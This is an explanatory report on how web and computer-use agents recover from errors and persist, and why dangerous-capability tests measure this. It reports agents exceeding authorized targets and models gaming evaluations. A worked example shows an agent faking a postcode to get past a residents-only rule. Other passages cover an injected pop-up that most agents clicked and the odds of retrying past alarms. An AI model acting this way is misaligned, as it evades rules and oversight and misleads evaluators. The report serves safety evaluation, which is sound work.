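# Error recovery and persistence in web agents as a dangerous-capability signal

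## Web agents, recovery, persistence and dangerous-capability testing

A web agent is an AI model that operates a browser. It reads, clicks, types and moves between pages until it has done what a user asked. A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop, including files and other programs. Companies sell both as assistants for chores such as filling in forms and updating customer records.

Web agents have to deal with servers that time out, sites that change their layout without notice, and their own mistakes, some of which come to light only much later. An agent's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what it does after something goes wrong. Its safety may also depend on this, because many of the things that keep people from doing harm online are ordinary obstacles, and an agent that is good at getting past obstacles may get past those too.

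### How an agent works through a task

Every web agent runs in a loop. The software around the model, known as the harness, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model. The model picks an action, and the harness carries it out and takes a new screenshot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version in *Computer Agent Arena*, a platform where people compare two agents on the same task. The agent receives a 1280-by-720-pixel screenshot and returns one command, such as a click, typing or a scroll. It can also signal that it has finished, has failed or needs the user. Other designs give the model the page's underlying code (HTML), or let it write short programs instead of moving a mouse. Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 papers on such agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2026) and found the field shifting from text towards images.

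Memory and a step budget both limit what an agent can do. Screenshots take up a lot of a model's context window, so harnesses discard old ones. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents the text of every earlier action but only the 20 most recent screenshots. A run ended when the agent declared success or failure, or after 100 calls to the model.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the agent's loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The machine's full state $s$ covers its databases, files and windows. At step $i$ the agent sees a screenshot $o_i$, which shows only part of that state, and chooses an action $a_i$ based on the instruction, the screenshot and whatever history it still holds. The action then changes the state, so that $s_i = T(s_{i-1}, a_i)$.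 Much of the difficulty comes from the gap between $s$ and $o$. An action can change something that is not on the screen, and the change remains after every screenshot of it has dropped out of the agent's memory.

Booking an appointment illustrates this. It is also a real use, and the demonstrations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for the model of that name, include an appointment at a US motor-vehicle office. Suppose a user wants an appointment on 5 March, a calendar entry and an email to their employer about the time off. At step 6, the agent types 05/03 into a form that takes the month first, so it requests 3 May.

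At step 10, the agent presses the search button and the server times out with an error message. Reloading the page will usually fix this. If the timeout had come after the agent pressed the final "Confirm" button, pressing it again might have created a second booking, so it would have been better to check for a confirmation email first.

At step 15 the agent reaches a page that the office redesigned last week, moving the "Continue" button from the bottom to a side panel. Nothing has failed and the agent has made no mistake. It should find the button if it reads the page afresh, but it will click on blank space if it is replaying a stored sequence of clicks.

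By step 30, the booking, the calendar entry and the email all show 3 May, and each screen looks fine on its own. Under the memory limit that Jang and colleagues used, the agent can still read that it typed 05/03 at step 6, but it no longer has the screenshot of the form, where a label showed that the month comes first. Correcting only the calendar entry would make the current screen look right but leave the booking wrong.

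### Recovery, adaptation and persistence

Recovery means noticing that something has gone wrong, finding the cause and restoring a state from which the agent can finish the task. A timeout is easy to notice because the error message is on the screen. The wrong date is harder at every stage because the agent has to suspect a problem that doesn't appear on any screen, trace it back some 24 steps, and repair the booking, the calendar and the email. An agent can fail at any of these stages, and a success rate alone doesn't show which.

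Adaptation means completing the same task when the layout, workflow or display has changed, as with the moved button. Persistence means continuing to pursue a task after a failure or a block, whether or not the agent succeeds. An agent that clicks a dead button forty times is persistent but has not recovered from the error. Recovery can also take very little persistence, as when an agent notices the wrong date, fixes all three records and stops.

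The word "persistence" has two other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one, and neither describes an agent that submits a booking form five times. In computer security, persistence is an intruder's continued hold on a hacked machine, for instance through a hidden program that restarts after every reboot. In writing about loss of control, it can mean that an AI system stays in operation when people try to shut it down or replace it.

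Most benchmarks report the clean-start success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes from an undisturbed starting state. The recovery rate is the share of failed or disturbed states from which the agent still completes the task. The two rates can differ widely. Hu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of one set of desktop tasks from a clean start, but recovered from only 21.7% of the states left by its own failed runs. This comparison somewhat understates the model's ability to recover, because a strong agent's few failures tend to come from harder tasks, but the recovery rate still could not have been predicted from the clean-start rate.

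### What a dangerous-capability evaluation looks for

A product benchmark shows developers and buyers roughly how often an agent does ordinary work under ordinary conditions. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, and developers use the result to decide on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

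The way to test a model depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer wants to know what the model does at its usual settings, while a safety tester wants to know the most it can do. Safety testers look for this upper limit partly because people with bad intentions will not keep to the usual settings, and partly because underrating a model can lead to a release without badly needed safeguards, while overrating it leads only to unnecessary ones.

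Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training or larger budgets to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The published scores are the highest the model reached at any effort setting.

A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup, as two studies of computer use show. Jang and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 at 29.3% on the 184 tasks of MyPCBench. Hu and colleagues reformulated the same tasks, used a different harness, and measured it at 85.0%. Both groups let the model use a command line as well as the screen, so command-line access alone does not explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a tester with only the lower figure would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

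The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives another reason not to take a low score at face value. It says that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and concludes that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment".

All of this concerns capability, which is what a model can do when a tester elicits it well, rather than propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted. In the launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, measured capability rose while measured propensity for unauthorized attacks fell. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a capability test, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In response to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a propensity test that gives a model a difficult or impossible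 task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, though a zero on OpenAI's own test does not rule out the behaviour elsewhere.

Recovery depends on both an agent's capability, such as whether it can trace a wrong date to its source, and its propensity, such as whether it checks its work without a reminder. Persistence is mostly a matter of propensity, although how far it gets an agent depends on the agent's skill at finding new approaches.

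### Benchmarks and scores at the end of 2026

OSWorld tests agents on tasks in a live Ubuntu desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing system settings. In 2024, agents succeeded about a sixth as often as people. Sager and colleagues attribute the gap to changing interfaces, switching between programs, and crowded screens. The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks, and gentic.news gives the human score as 72.4%. Agents now score well above that. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The somewhat older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and 78.7%, according to company figures that R&D World (2026) collected.

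OSWorld 2.0 is much harder than its predecessor. It consists of 108 long workflows on 31 self-hosted websites and professional desktop applications. Snorkel AI (2026), which supported the work, reports that the tasks average more than 300 steps and that the best system in the OSWorld 2.0 paper fully completed 20.6% of them.

Published OSWorld 2.0 scores need careful reading because companies usually quote partial credit. In a run that Steel.dev lists, Claude Opus 5 earned 68.3% partial credit but fully completed only 31.4% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, with 77.9% partial credit according to Tabbit and 41.7% when every checkpoint must pass according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). However, OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for Fable 5.1's system card, so these figures may not be comparable with the others. OpenAI's own 72.6% for GPT-6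 Astra is partial credit on the subset that runs without internet access. Passing most checkpoints while failing most tasks would be consistent with a single uncorrected error causing a long workflow to fail, but the scores do not show that this is the cause.

WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents only in the browser. It has 812 tasks with fixed instructions on self-hosted websites, and, according to *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a program checks the outcome. It has become less useful as a guide to the newest models, since OpenAI left it out of the computer-use scores it published for GPT-6 Astra.

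MyPCBench, the third of these tests, adds a user's personal history. Jang and colleagues filled a Linux desktop with 17 imitation web applications and the records of one fictional person, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*, including 1,812 bank transactions and 2,398 emails. One task is to pay a colleague back after checking in a chat application that she is among the user's contacts. About two thirds of the tasks involve several applications. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.6, fully solved 55.4% of all tasks but only 36% of those that spanned seven or more applications. By July, Claude Opus 4.8 led the official board with 62.0%, according to Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026). Hu and colleagues report a higher score of 85.0% for GPT 5.5, but they used their own setup.

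Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced newer models, Anthropic in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and OpenAI in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* later that month. OpenAI's announcement lists computer use among the improvements. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests long professional workflows more generally, with a pass rate of 45.9%.

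Hu and colleagues' recovery study, from October 2026, includes none of these. The strongest models it tested were GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, alongside three much weaker open-weight models. In February, Bengio and colleagues still listed "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" as something leading systems struggle with. That may be less true of the models released since.

### Useful agents and ordinary obstacles

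Developers have a strong commercial reason to make agents better at recovery. In Computer Agent Arena, Wang and colleagues collected 2,201 votes comparing pairs of agents. Users cared most about correct results, but they also preferred agents that corrected themselves over agents that didn't, even when both completed about the same amount of the work.

Web protections such as login pages, limits on repeated attempts, permission errors and confirmation boxes stop many people simply because going further is tedious or requires some skill. Suppose that the motor-vehicle office takes bookings only from residents of its own county, and the form rejects the user's postcode because the user lives in the next one. An agent with plenty of practice at repairing rejected forms could read the message, find the field responsible, enter a local postcode and submit the form again, the same steps that would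 have fixed the wrong date. A criminal using an agent to carry out a long fraud would benefit from the same skill, since frauds also run into timeouts and redesigned pages.

An agent can recover well without behaving badly. Part of recovery is working out why a step failed, and an agent that does this well should be better able to tell a broken server from a rule. But a test that counts only completed tasks gives it no credit for stopping. If the scoring program checks only for a confirmed appointment, it passes the agent with the false postcode and fails the one that told the user about the residents-only rule.

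## What recovery and repeated attempts do to success on long tasks

If an agent has the same chance $e$ of making an error at every step, and any error causes the task to fail, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 2%, it completes a 100-step task 13% of the time.

Now suppose the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors. Only the unrepaired ones ruin the task, so the error rate that matters falls from $e$ to $e(1-r)$, and the chance of success becomes

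$$P(n) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

The agent succeeds half the time ($P(n) = 1/2$) on tasks of roughly $0.69 / (e(1-r))$ steps. The table keeps the error rate at 2% and varies only the share of errors repaired.

| Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 300 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 13% | 0.2% | 34 steps |
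| 80% | 0.4% | 67% | 30% | 173 steps |
| 95% | 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 693 steps |

Raising the share of errors an agent repairs from 80% to 95% cuts unrepaired errors to a quarter, so the agent can complete tasks four times as long at the same success rate. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 average more than 300 steps, and at that length the same change raises success from 30% to 74%.

The share $r$ includes every slip that an agent fixes as it works, so it is broader than the recovery rate that Hu and colleagues measured. Their test started from states that the agent had already failed to correct.

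A tester cannot determine $r$ from success rates alone, because the formula depends only on the product $e(1-r)$. An agent that errs on 2% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors completes 67% of 100-step tasks, and so does one that errs on 0.4% of steps and repairs nothing. These equal scores would not let a tester predict how differently the agents perform on an unreliable website. If the site adds a fault on another 1% of steps and the first agent repairs those faults equally well, it still completes 55% of the tasks, while the second drops to 24%.

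### Half-lives and time horizons

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group times human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a curve of success against human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone.

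Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute a human would need for the task. This is the simple model above with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like a half-life, so an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

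Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, although Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

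In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp(-(t/s)^k)$, where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant when $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A value below 1 could mean that an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later.

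Ord had already raised another explanation in a 2025 footnote, which is that some tasks carry a higher risk of failure than others. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. The agent succeeds on 63% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 63% at ten minutes would give 6% at an hour, so the agent seems to become less likely to fail each minute as it goes, even though the risk never changes within any task. Nearly all of the successes at one hour come from the easy half.

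Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither a Weibull curve of this kind nor METR's own type of curve can rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks, however precisely the curve is measured. When Zhao simulated data with a constant failure rate and tasks of varying difficulty, $k$ was 0.53, lower than for most real agents.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations, because runs of the same task tend to agree if tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. For the strongest models, the estimates mostly suggested a rising one. But this reading assumes that the first half hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a half-hour task, and Zhao's experiments, described below, show that such an assumption can be wrong.

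The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

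None of this undermines the finding that agents now complete much longer tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It is also hard to tell from the trend how much recovery contributes, because the same doubling can come from an agent making half as many errors or from it repairing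 half of the errors it used to leave.

### When errors lead to more errors

The simple model assumes that every step is equally likely to fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

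To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models handled a long but correct history well, but they too became less accurate when it contained mistakes. This is probably because a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

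If seeing its own mistake makes an agent more likely to err again, this matters mainly during the repair, because in the simple model one unrepaired error already ruins the task. At the usual 2% error rate per step, the agent would complete a five-step repair without another error 90% of the time. If seeing the mistake raised the rate to 10%, that would fall to 59%.

The effect disappeared in models that reason before they answer. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. For models without reasoning, deleting the old answers helped, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Since the leading agents now reason before acting, the effect probably matters less than in 2025. However, Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic agent tests, including a simulated online shop.

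Reasoning models have a different weakness: they are less likely to get the early steps of a task right when the task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. When the chain had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got all of them right. When the same chain continued to step 48, only 573 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b.

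Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, and its error rate returned to the short-task level. These are small models doing arithmetic, so the numbers will not carry over to web agents, but restarting from a correct result might help them too. An agent booking an appointment could stop after filling in the form, check the date against the user's request, and start the next part with only the confirmed details. Someone or something has to verify those details first, because restarting does not correct a wrong date.

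### Success in at least one attempt, or in all of them

Recovery happens within a run. An agent can also start again from the beginning, and two measures describe how much that helps. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

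With $p = 0.3$ and five attempts, the chance of at least one success (pass@5) is 83%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.2%. Such an agent can be too unreliable to sell to users who would rely on it every day, since they need something close to pass^k. It can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can try repeatedly, and can tell when an attempt has worked, needs only pass@k.

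The 83% pass@5 assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the agent always fails on 40% of tasks, perhaps because it cannot operate a certain kind of menu, and succeeds half the time on the rest. A single attempt still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but pass@5 falls to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise the success rate above 60%. Because the agent's successes are concentrated on the same tasks, pass^5 rises from 0.2% to 1.9%.

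Real results look more like the second case. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of pairings of an AI with a task, every run had the same outcome. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent.

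Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured this for desktop tasks in OSWorld. Over ten attempts, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It therefore had mixed results on about 42% of the tasks and never solved about 22%. The table shows their results for three models over three runs, next to the figure expected if attempts were independent and all tasks were equally hard. The last two columns give the average success rate when the agent could retry up to five times.

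| Model | Single run | All three runs | All three, if independent | With retries, no explanation | With retries and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Retries helped more when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong. Sometimes the agent had done something reasonable that the scoring program did not accept, and trying again without further information would often lead to the same result. Clarifying the instructions before the run raised GPT-5's success rate to 68.1%, which is higher than its rate after five retries without an explanation, so that part of the gap has little to do with recovery.

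The simulated user could also see the evaluation results, which real users cannot. Outside a test, an agent often has to work out whether it has failed. A failed login is obvious at once, but an agent that has booked the wrong date may never detect the mistake, so it has no reason to try again.

### Larger budgets

An agent needs extra steps to recover from errors. If it errs on 2% of steps, it makes two errors on average in a 100-step task, and if each repair takes ten steps, it needs about 120 steps to finish. A test that stops it after 100 steps will record a failure, even if the agent was repairing every error.

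The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this in cybersecurity by varying how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) an agent could use in one attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. Earlier models had often stopped improving at much smaller budgets, which AISI attributes partly to poor recovery from failures.

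Longer attack simulations gave a similar result. Across seven models, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These results are consistent with newer models recovering better, but they do not prove it. A larger token budget also allows more careful planning and more approaches, and AISI could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. Extra tokens can also be wasted, for example when a run continues long after a fatal error. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate...*, a later AISI study found that larger budgets helped most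 when agents could check their own work and hardly at all when feedback was missing or late, as one would expect if noticing errors is the hard part.

A dangerous-capability score at one budget is therefore close to meaningless unless the tester reports the budget and checks whether success is still rising at that point. AISI's time horizons depend on a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the cap, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

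### Retries that are free only in a test

Testers usually return the machine to its starting state before each new attempt. On the real web, whatever the last attempt changed stays changed.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *WebRollback*, built an agent that can undo some of its own steps. After each action, the model judges whether things are going well. If not, it picks an earlier step, and the browser reloads the page address saved at that point. On live websites, the share of runs in which the agent got stuck and had to find its way back fell from 19% to 7%. On a set of 100 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 38.5% to 43.5%. The models are old by now, but the method still can't undo every action. As Zhang and colleagues point out, reloading an earlier page doesn't cancel a payment or unsend an email.

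Other attempts use up a limited supply. If a site locks an account after three wrong passwords, the fourth and fifth attempts do not exist. At $p = 0.3$, the chance of at least one success is then 66% instead of 83%. Attempts can also set off alarms. Let $d$ be the chance that a failed attempt alerts someone who then blocks the agent. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or someone stops it will succeed with probability

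$$\frac{p}{p + d - pd}.$$

With a 10% chance of detection after each failure, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time per attempt still gets through in 81% of cases. One that succeeds 1% of the time gets through in only 9%, although with unlimited attempts and no risk of detection it would almost certainly succeed eventually. Alarms therefore reduce success most for agents that rely on many unlikely attempts, which are also the agents whose scores rise most with a large test budget. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders responding to the agent, so the results show what an agent can do when nobody is trying to stop it.

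Some retries outside a test carry no penalty. Reloading a search page harms nobody, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of a program for as long as they like. A fraudster who fails to persuade one person can write to another. A test should allow retries without penalty where the real activity does and penalise them where it doesn't, so a single value of $k$ won't suit every threat.

### Unnoticed errors and harmful repairs

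The share of repaired errors, $r$, depends on how often an agent notices its errors and how often it fixes the ones it notices. An agent that notices 70% of its errors and fixes 90% of those has an $r$ of only 63%. Better repair skills can't help with errors the agent never notices. Suppose a quarter of the errors in the 2% example are silent, like the wrong appointment date. Even if the agent repairs every other error, silent errors still ruin 0.5% of steps, so its success rate over 100 steps can't exceed 61%. A single figure for $r$ wouldn't show this limit, especially if the tester measured it with visible faults such as error messages.

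The formula also assumes that a repair either works or changes nothing. In practice, repairs can do damage, and agents sometimes try to fix things that were fine, as when an agent presses "Confirm" again after a timeout and creates a second booking. The agent that fixes 80% of its errors completes 67% of 100-step tasks. If it also wrongly suspects a problem on 5% of its correct steps, and one in ten of those attempted fixes ruins the task, its success rate falls to about 41%.

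## Tests that break the network, the server or a tool

A fault-injection test causes an error on purpose and records what the agent does next. The tester puts a layer of software between the agent and the website or tool it is using. This layer usually passes everything through unchanged, but at chosen moments it returns an error message, adds a long delay or truncates the result.

Running the same task with and without the fault helps to separate agents that repair their errors from agents that simply make few, which a success rate alone can't do. If each run contains exactly one fault, and nothing else about the task changes, the share of faults that the agent repairs is roughly

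$$r_{\text{fault}} = \frac{\text{success rate with the fault}}{\text{success rate without it}}.$$

An agent whose success rate drops from 60% to 45% when faults are introduced has recovered from about three quarters of them. This figure applies only to the kind of fault tested.

### Broken connections in WAREX

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds everyday web failures to three existing benchmarks. All traffic between the agent's browser and the website goes through a proxy. The proxy has separate encrypted connections to the browser and the site, so it can decrypt a page, alter it and encrypt it again. The agent and the benchmark need no new code, and the site keeps working normally. The tester chooses which pages to break and how often, for example only on the first visit or on every third one.

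The main experiments used three faults. In a network error, the page hangs for ten seconds and the browser shows an error page. In a server error, the site returns code 500, the standard sign of an internal failure. In a JavaScript failure, the page's scripts arrive ten seconds late, so some buttons or images look broken. A person would reload the page in all three cases.

Kara and colleagues ran 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL (which imitates sites such as Amazon and Uber) and 643 from WebVoyager (which uses live websites). They used a different agent for each benchmark, but all three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the runs they label "fixed", the prompt also included an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

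| Success rate | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, "fixed" | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, "fixed" | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, network errors hurt performance mainly because the agent gave up. It took about 3 steps per task instead of 13 and often immediately reported that the task was impossible. The WebVoyager agent persisted but rarely recovered, taking 24 steps instead of 17 and completing only 2% of its tasks.

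The WebVoyager harness may have caused part of the drop in success. It sends the agent to Google after an error, which helps when one site is down but not when the connection is. Telling the agent to refresh the page instead of using Google restored nearly all of the lost success. GPT-4o could evidently handle a broken connection, so a tester who had run only the first version would have underestimated it. On REAL, the same advice raised the number of steps under network errors from 6 to 19, but the agent completed four tasks instead of five.

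The proxy can also insert content into a page. When Kara and colleagues added a pop-up offering free bitcoin to the REAL sites, GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks. The button led to a prank website, where one agent continued its shopping task by typing "laptop" into the search bar. Being able to reload pages doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed it is on the wrong site.

These agents were weak even when nothing was broken. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best agents are now far more capable. The low starting point also left few successes to measure. On WebArena, successes fell from about 82 to about 24. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026, although the method would work just as well on those agents.

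Training can improve this kind of recovery. For the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of recovery from the proxy's faults. Its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%. A developer can train a model on the same faults that a tester will later inject, so a fair test also needs fault types that the model was not trained on.

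### Finding another route

Reloading works only if the fault goes away. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) examines what usually goes wrong with agents' tools. It classifies 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Of the failures the researchers could fully classify, 91% were permanent and 71% produced an explicit error message. The true share of permanent failures is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a bug that they can reproduce. Silent failures may also be missing from the data because nobody noticed them.

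When Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in these proportions, the average task score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. They tested two versions of the same open-weight model, one with six times as many parameters as the other. The larger version did not keep a larger share of its score, but the data were too noisy to rule out a modest advantage.

A task can remain solvable after a permanent fault if there is another way to do it. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) ensured that there was always another way. They gave agents 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. To list the employees who earn more than average, for instance, an agent might use one function that does the whole job, or combine one that calculates the average with another that lists everyone above a given salary. The test disables the first suitable function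 the agent tries and returns an error message with an instruction to try a different one.

Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% to 41.1% accuracy and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. Three open-weight models lost similar shares of their accuracy. The message named the unavailable function, so the agents didn't have to diagnose the failure. In more than half of the failed runs, their searches never found the right function. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, but Qwen 2.5 lost only a little accuracy when the prompt contained just the three functions needed for both routes, so its main difficulty was finding the second route among thousands of functions.

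Wang, Hager and colleagues also ran a version in which none of the available functions could answer the question, so the agent should have given up. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to do so, while Qwen 2.5 generally failed to recognise that the task was impossible and kept trying. The two models differed in this way even though their accuracy was almost identical, at 64.0% and 64.1%, when every function worked. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and the main results include no models that reason at length before acting.

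### Repeating an action that may already have worked

An agent renewing a subscription might send the payment request and get a timeout. It sees the same error message whether the request never reached the payment service or the service charged the card and its reply got lost. In the first case the agent should send the request again, but in the second, sending it again will charge the customer twice.

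The agent can't safely assume that the payment went through either, because the subscription may lapse if it didn't. Before trying again, the agent can check the account's transactions for the charge. Alternatively, the payment service can prevent duplicate charges by accepting a unique label, known as an idempotency key, with each request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the first result without charging again.

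Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested agents on this problem in business workflows such as payments, database changes and software deployment. Every run with a fault has a matching run without one. Let $C_i = 1$ if the agent completes the clean run in pair $i$, and $F_i = 1$ if it completes the faulted run, with both being 0 otherwise. The conditional recovery rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

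The recovery score counts only tasks the agent completed when nothing went wrong, so an agent that can't use a payment system at all isn't also marked down for poor recovery.

In the main study, the service carried out the action and then lost the reply. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the clean runs, but their conditional recovery rate was 46.7%. Sah and colleagues then tested two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with faults at different moments. The table shows the newer models' combined conditional recovery rates on the four workflows in which a fault could also occur partway through.

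| Response to the fault | Before the action takes effect | Partway through | After it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a unique label | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a fault occurs before an operation has changed anything, a simple retry works as well as any other response. A fault partway through is much harder to repair because it leaves the system in a state that a fresh request was not designed for. In one workflow, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked the next attempt. Checking the system's state before retrying helped only in the cloud deployment, where it showed that the new service was already running, so the agent could move on to the next step.

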